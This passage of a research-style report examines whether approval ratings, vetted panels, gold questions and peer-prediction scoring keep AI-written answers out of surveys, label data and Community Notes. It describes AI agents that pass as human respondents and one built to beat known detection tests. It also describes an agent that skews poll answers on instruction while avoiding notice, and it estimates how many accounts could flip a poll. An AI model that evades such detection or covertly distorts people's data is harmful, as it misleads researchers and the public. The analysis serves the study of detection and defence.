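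Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026) are running a larger study of AI assistance, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*. They plan to recruit about 3,000 people from Prolific, along with comparison groups from other platforms, by the end of December 2026. They will report AI use separately for each detection method, which should show how much the estimates depend on the method.

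## Do approval ratings and vetted panels keep AI out of surveys?

Approval ratings do very little to keep AI out of surveys. They became trusted because they screened out careless people, which they did very well at first. But researchers on Prolific approve work done with ChatGPT at almost the same rate as work done without it. Vetted panels, which verify members' identities and track them across surveys, have better defenses, though most of the evidence for those defenses comes from the companies that sell the panels.

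### Why researchers trusted a 95% rating

Two experiments published in 2014 compared Mechanical Turk workers with approval ratings above and below 95%, the site's default cutoff. In the first, 458 high-rated and 236 low-rated workers took a personality survey for 50 cents. About 70% of each group also received three attention checks. One asked which sports they liked but hid an instruction to ignore the question and click "Next". Another asked whether they had ever had a fatal heart attack while watching television.

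Only 2.6% of high-rated workers failed a check, compared with 33.9% of low-rated workers, and 16% of the low-rated group reported the fatal heart attack. High-rated workers also gave more consistent answers, whether or not they had received the checks. The researchers concluded that a rating above 95% was enough to ensure good data without attention checks.

The second experiment attracted 537 high-rated workers in less than two days, but no more than 30 workers rated below 90% had taken part after ten days and a pay rise from 70 cents to $1. The researchers thought it more likely that the site had driven out its bad workers than that customers were approving bad work, which would make high ratings less reliable.

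Later surveys suggested the opposite. In August 2018, about a quarter of the responses to one Mechanical Turk survey looked untrustworthy, although every worker had an approval rating of at least 95%. These responses came from foreign, duplicated or blacklisted internet addresses, or from people who claimed two or more rare traits, such as gang membership and an artificial limb. In July 2020, 27% of responses looked untrustworthy, and the share of workers who claimed an artificial limb had risen from under 5% to 20%. The rating still helped a little, since 38% of responses looked untrustworthy in a June 2020 survey that didn't require one.

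Marshall, Goguladinne and colleagues (2023), in *Who Broke Amazon Mechanical Turk?*, ran the same survey four times over nine years. The share of unusable data rose from just over 2% in October 2013 to almost 90% in June 2022. Chatbots can't have caused this rise, because ChatGPT wasn't released until November 2022.

Researchers responded by raising the threshold. *A panel for lemons?* recommends a 99% rating instead of 95%, and Denison's guide for Prolific users gives the same figure. Others also require a long record. A common requirement is 5,000 accepted tasks, which takes a worker more than two months of effort to reach, according to *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021).

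### How a rating gets to 99%

An approval rating falls only when a customer rejects a worker's submission, and customers rarely do. Edelman, Moss and Rosenzweig report that almost 90% of researchers on Mechanical Turk rejected less than 1% of submissions, and only 4% ever rejected more than 5%. Their figures come from CloudResearch, a company that helps researchers recruit participants.

Researchers have several reasons to be lenient when reviewing responses. Rejection takes away a worker's pay, which worries both researchers and the ethics boards that oversee them. A rejected worker can post a bad review that discourages others from joining the researcher's next study. Checking a response carefully also costs more than the few cents saved by rejecting it, so many researchers approve whole batches at once.

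As a result, nearly everyone scores near the top. Gaikwad, Morina and colleagues (2019) observed in *Boomerang* that paid crowdsourcing platforms suffer from low-quality work even though most of their workers have high reputation scores. On another online labor market, the share of workers with a perfect five-star rating rose from 32% to 85% in six years. CloudResearch has called Mechanical Turk's reputation system broken, though the company sells a list of pre-approved workers as the remedy.

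Even a researcher who read every response would have trouble spotting a capable AI respondent by the usual signs. Edelman and colleagues recommend grounds for rejection such as giving the same answer to every question, finishing impossibly fast, typing gibberish and failing several attention checks. These are mostly signs of carelessness, and Westwood's agent showed little of it. Edelman and colleagues also list pasted answers, which could expose a chatbot user, but only if the researcher has recorded pasting.

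In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to the ratings of people who use AI. They obtained ChatGPT histories and Prolific records from 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched the times of the chats to 712,930 survey submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to 7,100 of the submissions, or 1%.

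Researchers approved 99.6% of the submissions made with ChatGPT and 99.7% of the others. In 60 cases the workers' chats showed that the study had banned AI, and researchers approved all 60.

At these rejection rates, an approval threshold does little to keep out AI. Denison's standard allows two rejections in 200 submissions. If researchers reject 0.4% of an account's work, the rate for work done with ChatGPT, the account has a 95% chance of meeting the standard. At 0.3%, the rate for work done without ChatGPT, the chance is 98%. The standard would therefore admit nearly all accounts in both groups.

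The comparison has some flaws. About three quarters of the workers also used other AI services, so some of the work counted as unassisted probably involved AI. Many of the studies may have allowed AI. Most important, these workers typically consulted a chatbot about part of a survey, and researchers might reject an autonomous agent's work more often.

If researchers rejected just 5% of AI work, only about one AI-run account in 400 would get through 200 submissions with two rejections or fewer. A strict threshold can combine many weak signals, but only if researchers act on them. The 60 approvals don't rule out a 5% rejection rate where AI is banned, since 60 approvals in a row would still happen about one time in 20 at that rate.

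Researchers may not notice the AI use. Just over half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, and Prolific's optional detector for AI assistance covers only open-ended questions. Sehgal and colleagues suggest that platforms also combine evidence about each worker across many studies. In their data, 21 of the 408 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and excluding them cut the rate of assisted submissions from 1% to 0.4%. A platform couldn't identify those workers from their approval ratings.

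### The argument from account history

Rothschild and colleagues' strongest defense of panels is that each account builds up a history. An agent can get through one survey by passing for a person for perhaps ten minutes, but to last in a panel it would have to keep up one identity and a plausible record for months, on devices that raise no suspicion, while the platform searches for accounts that behave alike. Nobody has shown an agent doing this, let alone enough agents to change a survey's results.

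Gordon also argues, in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, that a single account can't earn much on a good platform, because good platforms allow one account per person and limit the surveys each member receives. Anyone caught loses the account and its earnings and, he writes, is blacklisted across platforms. He thinks most platforms would find such an agent "trivial to catch".

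The search for similar accounts is the most convincing part of this defense, because it gets stronger as an operator adds accounts. Checking for consistency over time is less convincing. If an honest member contradicts an earlier answer once in every 100 repeated questions, 39% of honest members will have contradicted themselves at least once after 50 such questions, so the panel has to tolerate some contradictions. Software can avoid contradictions by storing its past answers, as Westwood's agent already did within a single survey.

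A good history also doesn't show who is answering today. The workers in Sehgal and colleagues' study had real identities and records, but two thirds of them had used ChatGPT on a survey at least once.

The date of a record matters too. An account that did thoughtful work before late 2022 almost certainly had a person behind it at the time, because software that could do such work was not yet widely available. The same record built in 2026 is much weaker evidence of a human. Researchers could prefer older accounts, but that would shut out newcomers and would not catch old accounts that had changed hands.

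Gordon's argument about money doesn't cover someone trying to influence a particular poll, whose main obstacle is being selected for it. Prolific has about 102,000 active members in the United States. Suppose a panel of that size chose 1,500 members at random for a poll, and all of them answered. An operator would need about 2,040 accounts to expect 30 places in the sample, roughly the few dozen that Westwood argues could matter in a close race. At the $24 to $189 estimated earlier for an account that survives a year, those accounts would cost $49,000 to $386,000.

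This protection weakens if real members ignore invitations, because AI-run accounts that respond more reliably than people are overrepresented in the sample. If only one person in five responds but every AI-run account does, about 410 accounts would be enough, at a cost of roughly $10,000 to $77,000.

The lack of a public demonstration is weak evidence that agents can't last in a panel, because outside researchers who enrolled agents without permission would break the panel's rules and contaminate other people's studies, and a fraudster who succeeded would have no reason to publish. Gordon has invited Westwood to run his agent against Prolific's checks, which would be a useful test of the detector. But to test account history, a panel would have to let agents enroll and then follow them for months.

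The measurements in the previous section, which found few agents on Prolific, are better evidence than this argument. They came from checks on how respondents took a survey, not from ratings. *Mission Possible*, a March 2026 study by Çelebi, Exley and colleagues, used another such check. According to *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), 98% of Prolific respondents passed its video-based attention check, compared with 17% of 240 runs by AI agents. An approval threshold that admits 98% of honest accounts and 95% of AI-assisted ones separates the two groups far less well. The video check may become less effective, since Westwood reports that current models can easily get past video checks.

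### What vetted panels check

Some survey companies vet members before admitting them and monitor them afterwards. One, Verasight, published a reply to Westwood in the month his paper came out, *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025). The company says every member must confirm a US mobile number from a paid carrier, which rules out free internet numbers. It compares members' details with public records such as the voter file, monitors where each sign-up came from, and checks that members answer from the place where they registered. It also looks for implausible changes in a member's answers over weeks and months, and limits how many surveys each member can take.

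These are Verasight's claims about its own product, and it offers no test of them. Several are still sensible. A phone number from a paid carrier should cost an operator far more than the $0.26 verification discussed earlier, and matching the voter file requires a real person's details. But most of the checks only establish who registered, so someone who registers honestly and then lets software answer would pass them.

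Verasight organized its reply around five things that Westwood thinks every panel should disclose. He would treat any panel that can't or won't provide them as high-risk.

| What Westwood asks panels to disclose | What Verasight says it does |
|---|---|
| How, and how often, they recheck members' identity and engagement | Tracks answers over weeks and months and removes inconsistent members |
| How many surveys a member may take per day or week | Limits the number and never sends members straight from one survey to another |
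| How many surveys each member took in the last 1, 7 and 30 days | Says its members take fewer than those on other platforms |
| How many quality checks each member passed or failed, and any reports of AI use | Collects quality data in every survey and tracks it across surveys |
| Whether members answer from their registered location, and whether they use a VPN, which hides it | Says it can verify both |

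Verasight's reply gives no figures for any of the five, so a customer can't tell from it whether the limit is two surveys a week or twenty, or how many members the company has removed. The limit matters because, in the cost model, an account was profitable at ten surveys a month but barely so at two.

A researcher could learn a good deal from Westwood's list about how hard a panel looks for AI-run accounts, but not how many it misses. To measure that, he also wants panels to audit their members aggressively and publish the results. He thinks panels that run the whole survey themselves can catch fraud more easily than those that send members to another company's survey page, where the panel can't watch them answer. He doubts that identity checks can solve the problem, because they can't guarantee that the person who passed is the one who completes the survey. Personhood credentials, which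 are digital proofs that someone is a real and unique person, have the same weakness.

### A panel that faked its own data

In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New Hampshire charged eight people with selling fabricated survey data. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Hampshire named two market research firms, Op4G and Slice, which both maintained panels, in *Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy to Bill $10 Million*. At least four defendants have since pleaded guilty. Three had done so by March 2026, according to the office's *Third Man Pleads Guilty*, and the fourth did so in August.

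The scheme began in 2014 and didn't depend on AI. According to the U.S. District Court, District of New Hampshire's *Plea Agreement* (2025) for Ryan Stoudt, a sales executive, employees recruited colleagues, friends and relatives to take the same surveys repeatedly while posing as different respondents. They called these people "ants", gave each an ID number and paid them per survey. The ants lived in the United States, Serbia, India, Brazil and elsewhere. Stoudt told colleagues that one 2020 survey of adults with psoriasis or psoriatic arthritis, which paid $6, took only two or three minutes.

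Clients threw out surveys that were finished too quickly or came repeatedly from the same internet address, and they used screening questions to exclude people outside the target group. The conspirators coached the ants to get past these checks and sometimes mixed the fake answers with real ones, which they called "scrambling the eggs". Over about six years, fabricated data helped generate roughly 90% of the two firms' revenue. The firms billed more than $10 million for tainted work.

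According to WZID's *Rye man pleads guilty in multi-million dollar fraud scheme* (2026), the scheme had at least 64 victims, including Google, Seattle Children's Hospital and several universities. Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a 'gut punch' for researchers* (2026) reports that a whistleblower, Kristen Tripphahn, exposed it. She became Op4G's chief operating officer in February 2022 and discovered the fraud about six months later, when it had been running for about eight years.

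David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, had used Op4G for a study of mindfulness. An FBI agent told him that not all of the company's data were fake but that there was no way to know how badly his own were affected. He discarded the data and reran the survey, and the main findings held with slightly different numbers. Either few of the original answers were fake, or the fake ones were close enough to real answers to make little difference. In June 2026, at the authors' request, a journal retracted another study that had used Op4G.

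This case shows that paid people can get past the checks that survey buyers commonly use. But the panel's own managers were running the fraud and had no reason to look for fake members, so it doesn't show that outsiders can get past a careful panel's vetting.

AI would make such a scheme easier to run. The conspirators had to recruit and pay the ants and trust them to keep quiet. Westwood estimates that an AI agent costs a few cents per survey, and a fraudulent panel that used agents would need fewer people, so fewer could report it to the FBI.

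Westwood's list wouldn't have protected Op4G's clients either, because Op4G itself would have supplied the answers. Clients can rely on such disclosures only if someone outside the company can check them, for example by contacting a random sample of the members who supposedly took part.

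## What happens to crowdsourced labels when workers use AI?

Op4G's clients had no answer key for questions about people's health and opinions, but buyers of labels often have one. Workers who use AI may well give buyers better labels on tasks with right answers, but using AI defeats the purpose of tasks that ask for people's preferences. There, the usual quality checks tend to favor workers with better models.

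### Summaries that ChatGPT wrote

For *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarize the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words, about six months after ChatGPT's release. The task is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot. It came from an older study of how information gets lost when people summarize, so the summaries were useful only if people wrote them.

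The researchers trained a classifier on human summaries from the older study and on 320 that they generated with ChatGPT. It told the two apart about 99% of the time. It then flagged 21 of 46 new summaries (46%) as AI-written at its normal setting and 15 (33%) at a strict one. With so few summaries, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 61%. Keystroke records supported the classifier's results. Workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier flagged none of those.

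In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task on Prolific that July and estimated that AI had written about a third of the summaries. Two of the six authors worked for Prolific. The team then split 720 workers into nine groups to test ways of discouraging AI use. Some workers saw a request, some faced an obstacle, and some got both. The table shows the estimated share who used AI.

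| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Asked to use their own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Asked not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Directly asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use each had little effect alone, but together they cut AI use by over 40%. Asking workers afterwards was not a reliable check, since only 11 of the 31 identified by impossibly fast work or leftover text from the ChatGPT page admitted using AI.

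The AI-written summaries were much more similar to one another than the human ones were (46% against 27% on a similarity measure). They also kept more of the abstract's key terms (40% against 31%), a measure that earlier research found closely tracks people's judgments of quality. A buyer who graded summaries by key terms would have given the AI-assisted workers better records. Workers whom the team asked directly not to use AI kept fewer key terms.

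The published version of *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* also reports that workers who admitted using AI finished in 22% less time. For someone paid by the piece, that raises hourly earnings by about 28% and means reaching a minimum of 200 submissions sooner.

### What researchers notice now

These figures are more than three years old and come from a task that suits chatbots unusually well. More recently, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, most of them in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026 for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 said they had seen AI-generated material in their data.

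That 44% is a share of researchers, not of answers, so someone who spotted one chatbot reply among 1,000 counts the same as someone who spotted 500. People who worried about the problem were also more likely to volunteer for the survey. On the other hand, some researchers may have seen nothing because they didn't look. Among those with more than five years' experience of crowdsourcing, 60% had seen AI material. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

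Most of the 44 researchers relied on their own judgment to spot AI use, and five used detection software. The most common clues were writing that sounded like AI and suspiciously fast work, each cited by 28 researchers. Only 17 rejected the suspect submissions, which lowered the worker's approval rating, and 13 took no action against the worker.

In the most direct recent measurement, Sehgal and colleagues found that ChatGPT had contributed to about 1% of submissions on Prolific. That is much lower than the rate among workers summarizing medical abstracts, but few studies on Prolific are as tedious as that task.

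### Why gold questions favor AI

Suppose a buyer sets 20 gold questions and admits anyone who gets at least 17 right. A worker who is right 80% of the time on their own has a 41% chance of passing, while a model that is right 90% of the time has an 87% chance. The worker would therefore more than double their chance of getting in by copying the model's answers.

A harder test makes this worse. The table assumes that 1,000 accounts apply, 900 run by people who are right 80% of the time and 100 by a model that is right 90% of the time.

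| Pass mark out of 20 | People who pass | AI-run accounts that pass | AI share of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 80% | 99% | 12% |
| 17 | 41% | 87% | 19% |
| 19 | 7% | 39% | 39% |
| 20 | 1% | 12% | 54% |

If the buyer requires a perfect score, only about 23 of the 1,000 applicants get in, and more than half of them are AI. A longer test doesn't help either. With 100 gold questions and a pass mark of 85, the person's chance of passing falls to 13% and the model's rises to 96%, because a longer test measures accuracy more precisely and the model is more accurate than the person.

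The numbers reverse on tasks where people still do better than models. On those tasks, gold questions screen out AI along with careless workers, but a buyer would have to keep checking that people still do better.

### Scoring what the model can't supply

If accuracy doesn't separate people from AI, a buyer could look instead for something people share with one another and not with a model. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, developed a way to measure this. (This is a different Zhang from the one who compared survey platforms.) Their method belongs to a family called peer prediction, which scores workers by comparing their answers with other workers' answers, so the buyer needs no answer key. It works like this:

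1. Several workers label the same items, and the buyer also has a language model label them.
2. The buyer sorts the items into groups by the model's label.
3. Within each group, the buyer counts how often two workers gave the same answer to the same item.
4. From this the buyer subtracts how often one worker's answer to an item matches the other's answer to an item drawn at random from the same group. This is the agreement to expect by chance.
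5. The worker's score is the average over the groups, with larger groups counting for more.

Suppose Priya and Tom each mark 20 comments as offensive or fine, and the model calls ten of them offensive.

| Workers' answers | Model says offensive | Model says fine |
|---|---|---|
| Both say offensive | 5 | 1 |
| Only Priya says offensive | 1 | 1 |
| Only Tom says offensive | 1 | 1 |
| Both say fine | 3 | 7 |

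In the first group, they agree on 8 of 10 comments. Each marked 6 of the 10 as offensive, so by chance they would agree 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Their score for the group is 0.80 − 0.52 = 0.28. In the second group, they also agree on 8 of 10, but each marked only 2 as offensive, so chance agreement is 68% and the score is 0.12. The groups are the same size, so the final score is the average of the two, 0.20.

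Suppose a third worker, Lee, pastes in the model's labels. Within the first group, Lee labels every comment "offensive." Priya's answers match Lee's on 60% of those comments, and they would match just as often if the buyer shuffled them, so Lee scores zero. The same happens in the second group. Two workers who copied the model would also score zero, even though they would agree on every comment.

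| Pair | Plain agreement | Older peer-prediction score | Score within the model's groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya and Tom | 80% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Priya and Lee | 70% | 0.20 | 0 |
| Lee and another copier | 100% | 0.50 | 0 |

The older score also subtracts chance agreement but doesn't account for the model's labels. The two copiers look like the best workers in the pool by both that score and plain agreement.

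When a question has more than two possible answers, the method first learns from the data which pairs of answers count as agreement. For example, on a preference scale from 0 to 4, a 3 and a 4 might count as agreement if they appear on the same item more often than expected by chance.

#### How well it works

The example assumes that Lee's copied labels are identical to the buyer's. But a model can answer the same question differently each time, and Lee may be using a different model from the buyer, so Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested their assumptions with five models on two sets of real labels. One contained 3,459 social media comments that Mechanical Turk workers had rated as hateful, offensive or toxic. The other contained 10,461 pairs of chatbot replies that people recruited through Prolific had compared.

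The strictest assumption, that sorting by the buyer's labels would remove all the agreement that comes from copying, generally failed. Some agreement remained even when the buyer and the copier used the same model, and often much more remained when they used different ones. A weaker assumption, that human workers still agree with one another more than copied labels agree with anything, generally held when the buyer and the copier used the same model.

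The weaker assumption is enough to catch workers who copy the model on some or all items and answer honestly on the rest, but not workers who form their own opinion on each item and then blend it with the model's. Zhang, Pang and colleagues think that such blending is rare among people who are only trying to save effort, and that catching it might require many verified answers.

Next, they replaced some of the real workers with simulated cheaters who copied GPT-4, answered at random, or nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows how often a randomly chosen real worker outscored a randomly chosen cheater, where 50% is no better than chance.

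| Task | Plain agreement | Older peer prediction | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful or not | 66% | 84% | 85% |
| Offensive or not | 80% | 92% | 94% |
| Toxic or not | 60% | 89% | 91% |
| Which reply is better | 65% | 70% | 85% |

The new method barely improved on the old one for the first three tasks but did much better on preferences. GPT-4's preference labels initially agreed with human labels more closely than two human experts agreed with each other, so a worker who copied GPT-4 would have looked better than an expert. Sorting by GPT-4's own labels removed that advantage. The new method was also more consistent. In the worst tenth of trials on preferences, the old method did no better than 43%, compared with 77% for the new one.

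Even at 85%, a cheater outscores a real worker about one time in seven, so a strict cutoff would reject honest people too. Some workers treated as honest may also have already been cheating, which nobody could check. A buyer who doesn't know which model workers use can compute the score with several models and keep the lowest. When there are only a few copiers, or each uses a different model, older statistical methods do well because the copiers stand out from the other workers.

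The method also depends on people seeing something that models miss. If models become better than people at a task, the agreement that remains between people may come from shared errors, which the method would reward. The method therefore works best for tasks where human opinion is the standard.

### When the human judgment is the product

Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that buyers ask whether they want to learn how people behave, what they prefer or what they think, and if so, whether the variety of answers matters. They expect AI to do the most damage when both are true.

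If a worker uses AI to supply a factual label, such as whether a photograph contains a stop sign, the buyer loses little, though asking a model directly would probably cost less. The buyer should still find out whether workers used AI, because a majority vote can't correct a mistake that several workers copied from the same model.

Preference ratings are the opposite case. Developers train chatbots partly on people's choices between pairs of replies. Suppose 35% of people would prefer the blunter of two replies, while a popular model always picks the more polite one. If 30 of 100 workers paste in the model's choice, only about 25 of the 100 will report preferring the blunt reply. The developer would be training its chatbot partly on another model's choices, and would underestimate how many people disagree with that model.

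Many tasks fall in between. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 14 of the 120 researchers who answered a question about AI use in crowdsourcing said it was never acceptable. About half accepted it in some cases, most often for polishing the language of a worker's own answer. Another ten named factual tasks. But polishing can make answers less varied, which is a problem if the buyer is studying how people write.

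### Community Notes: AI may write, but only people rate

Community Notes, the fact-checking program on X (formerly Twitter), applies this distinction at scale. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. The ratings are crowdsourced labels meant to capture human agreement.

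New contributors to Twitter's Community Notes earn the right to write notes by rating them. According to Social Media Today, they need a "Rating Impact" of at least 5, which they build up when their ratings match the community's eventual verdict. Twitter said this rule improved the quality of notes so much that it extended the rule to existing contributors, according to BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive*.

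In September 2025, X began letting AI write notes too. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this arrangement, in which people and AI both write notes but only people rate them. The AI writers are declared bots, and X labels their notes as AI-generated.

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who all work on the program at SpaceXAI, describe a separate threshold that AI writers have to pass in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. A new AI writer submits 50 test notes, which software grades. At least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must not read as abusive, and enough must resemble notes that people have found helpful. Of the 65 accounts that began, 52 submitted all 50 notes, and 47 of those (90%) passed.

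After that, each AI writer's daily limit depends on how people rate its notes. X subtracts the number of notes rated not helpful from the number rated helpful and divides by the total. If a writer's last 200 notes include 30 helpful, 10 not helpful and 160 without a verdict, the result is 10%, which allows 50 notes a day. A result of 20% allows 500. Unlike a one-time entry test, this limit falls if the writer's work gets worse.

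The AI writers have done well under these rules. An early count by the Tow Center, reported in the Columbia Journalism Review, found that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day. In June 2026, X's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes that people rated helpful enough to show, though its notes received only 22% of all ratings. Among posts with such a note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people. A journalist at Indicator objects that a project meant to involve the public now depends on a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers, and that how they set up their AI writers affects which topics and languages the notes cover.

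Independent researchers also found that raters liked AI notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 0.1 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and the advantage shrank towards both extremes. X publicly showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human notes, partly because it gave AI writers access to posts later and their notes collected fewer ratings. Among raters who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes did better.

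### Raters who manipulate the result

The program is weakest at the rating stage. X's algorithm treats each rating as the sum of four parts: the average rating, the rater's general generosity, the note's helpfulness, and the match between the rater's political viewpoint and the note's. If a left-leaning rater praises a left-leaning note, the algorithm attributes much of that praise to the match. To appear publicly, a note needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint that isn't too extreme.

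The algorithm also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) shows that this works roughly like adding nine neutral ratings. Suppose ten people each rate a note 0.8 higher than their habits and viewpoint would predict. Its score is 8 ÷ 19 = 0.42, so it appears. If one more person rates it 0.4 lower than predicted, the score falls to 7.6 ÷ 20 = 0.38, and the note no longer qualifies.

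In a replay of X's public data, Laprevotte found that one established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted. Getting a note shown was harder, and five accounts together succeeded only 4.0% of the time. Laprevotte proposes showing a note when the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for several notes X has already shown. That would cut one account's success at suppressing notes to 5.6% but raise five accounts' success at getting them shown to 17.7%.

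X also applies a reputation threshold to raters, ignoring anyone whose ratings match the community's eventual verdicts less than two thirds of the time. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this filter with 10,750 simulated raters, some of whom deliberately marked down good notes. The filter removed most of these bad raters when there were few of them. Once they made up about 12% of raters, they shifted the verdicts to match their own ratings and so passed the filter. The algorithm then published no genuinely helpful notes.

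When the bad raters attacked only notes with one political leaning, they needed to make up about 20% of raters to suppress all of those notes. Notes with the other leaning were unaffected. If the honest raters were polarized or chose notes by viewpoint, as few as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

The team's data included about 1.15 million raters on X, so reaching 12% would take roughly 157,000 extra accounts. An operation that large would be expensive and conspicuous. Laprevotte's result is more worrying because a handful of accounts with good records could influence single notes without breaking the whole system.

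Both studies simulated the manipulation, and neither tried to count AI-run accounts among real raters. The rule that only people rate is hard to enforce through reputation, because an account earns its standing by predicting the verdict, and X's own AI writer already makes such predictions. It deletes its notes after as few as three ratings if its software predicts that they will fail.

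## How far can a result be trusted after a threshold has been applied?

A reputation threshold removes some AI entries and some people from a platform. Whether the result becomes more trustworthy depends on which group loses the larger share, and on how the platform combines the remaining entries.

### The share of AI after a filter

Let p be the share of accounts that AI runs before the filter, a the chance that an AI-run account passes it, and b the chance that a person passes. Among the accounts that pass, the share run by AI is

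p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

Suppose 1,000 accounts apply and AI runs 100 of them, or 10%. People pass the threshold 60% of the time, so 540 get in. If the AI-run accounts are crude bots that pass 5% of the time, 5 get in and the AI share drops to 0.9%. If they are patient accounts that pass 90% of the time, 90 get in and the AI share rises to 14%. In the second case, the threshold excludes 360 people and 10 AI-run accounts, and the AI share would have been lower without it.

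If a is the share of AI-run accounts that pass the threshold and b is the share of people who pass, the filter multiplies the number of AI-run accounts per person by a/b. It therefore helps when people pass more often than AI and does harm when they pass less often. Raising the threshold helps only if it lowers AI's pass rate by a larger proportion than people's.

Real pools contain both crude and patient AI-run accounts. If the 100 AI-run accounts are split evenly between the two, about 2 crude ones and 45 patient ones pass, and the AI share falls only from 10% to 8%. Nearly all the remaining AI-run accounts would be patient ones, which the filter mostly misses. Tchernichovski and Jacoby make the same point about detection tests, which remove the agents they catch and leave the ones whose strategies work.

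The next table applies the formula to filters that researchers have measured, starting each time from a pool that is 10% AI.

| Filter | AI that passes | People who pass | AI share afterwards | Pass rates from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% approval over 200 submissions, for work done with ChatGPT | 95% | 98% | 9.7% | Sehgal and colleagues |
| Video attention check, for AI agents | 17% | 98% | 1.9% | Çelebi, Exley and colleagues |
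| Five AI tests, for commercial agents working alone | 0% | 98% | 0% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Four of those tests, for an agent built to beat them | 100% | 98% | 10.2% | Zhang and colleagues |

The last two rows use almost the same tests, but their outcomes are completely different because one agent's designer knew the tests. A platform can measure b by running its filter on people whose identity it has checked in person, but it can't measure a for agents it has never seen. Any AI share it calculates after filtering is therefore only as accurate as its guess about who is trying to get in.

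### How many answers flip a poll

Even a small share of AI answers can reverse the lead in a close poll. If 1,500 people split 50% to 48%, the leader has 750 supporters and the other candidate has 720. Adding 31 AI answers for the second candidate, 2% of the enlarged sample, makes it 751 to 750. In general, one-sided answers reverse a lead once they exceed the number of people times the lead, here 1,500 × 0.02 = 30.

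Westwood did this calculation for seven leading national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents. Depending on the poll, 10 to 52 one-sided answers would have changed who was ahead. By the formula, those numbers correspond to leads of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 points. Putting the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97 such answers.

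Getting that many answers into a poll could take hundreds or thousands of accounts, as estimated earlier for a panel the size of Prolific's. Westwood says the most exposed polls use river sampling, which recruits whoever clicks on an invitation while browsing. Polls that start from random phone numbers or postal addresses are probably immune, because an AI-run account can't volunteer for them. *Public opinion trends in American society* makes the same distinction between samples that people can opt into and samples that researchers choose in advance, and says the risk is close to nil in face-to-face surveys such as the General Social Survey.

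Flipping one close poll is also less impressive than it sounds, because chance often does the same. If the electorate splits 50 to 48, an honest random sample of 1,500 will show the wrong candidate ahead about 22% of the time. Treating a two-point lead as settled is therefore a mistake even without AI.

Averaging several polls shrinks chance errors, because they point in different directions, but it doesn't remove the bias from AI answers that all favor one side. In an average of ten such polls, chance alone would put the wrong candidate ahead less than 1% of the time. Westwood simulated an operator who got into five polls out of ten and added fewer than 30 answers to each sample of 1,500. Thirty answers would move the lead in each affected poll by about two points, and so the ten-poll average by about one. That could make a narrow lead look like a tie, while each of the five polls would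 still look normal.

### AI answers with no agenda

Most AI respondents are probably run for money by operators who don't care who wins. Their answers can still move a poll if they differ from people's. If AI gives a fraction c of the answers, the result moves by c times the gap between the average AI answer and the average human answer.

Westwood's agent shows how large that gap can be. With no political instructions, and with personas drawn to resemble the American population, it chose the Democratic candidate for president in 2028 by 56% to 38%. If people favored the Republican by two points and such agents supplied 4% of the answers, the lead would shrink to 1.2 points. At 10%, it would disappear. It takes about five times as many of these agents to shift the result as much as agents that all answer for one side. This was one model from 2025, and another might lean less or lean the other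 way.

When told to favor Republicans, the agent chose the Republican candidate 97% of the time without becoming more conspicuous. Only about a quarter of its personas called themselves Republicans, much as before. Pollsters often adjust a sample to correct its mix of parties, but that adjustment would have changed little here.

Zhang and colleagues asked respondents to rate how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average was 0.86 among people who took the survey in person and 2.33 on Mechanical Turk. After the researchers removed every Mechanical Turk response that had failed an AI test, that group's average fell to 1.22, which was no longer reliably different from the in-person average. Filtering removed about three quarters of the gap. AI users were more likely to differ from everyone else on this question than on any other, so the result gives little indication of how much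 filtering would change the average on, say, a question about housing costs.

### Worst-case bounds

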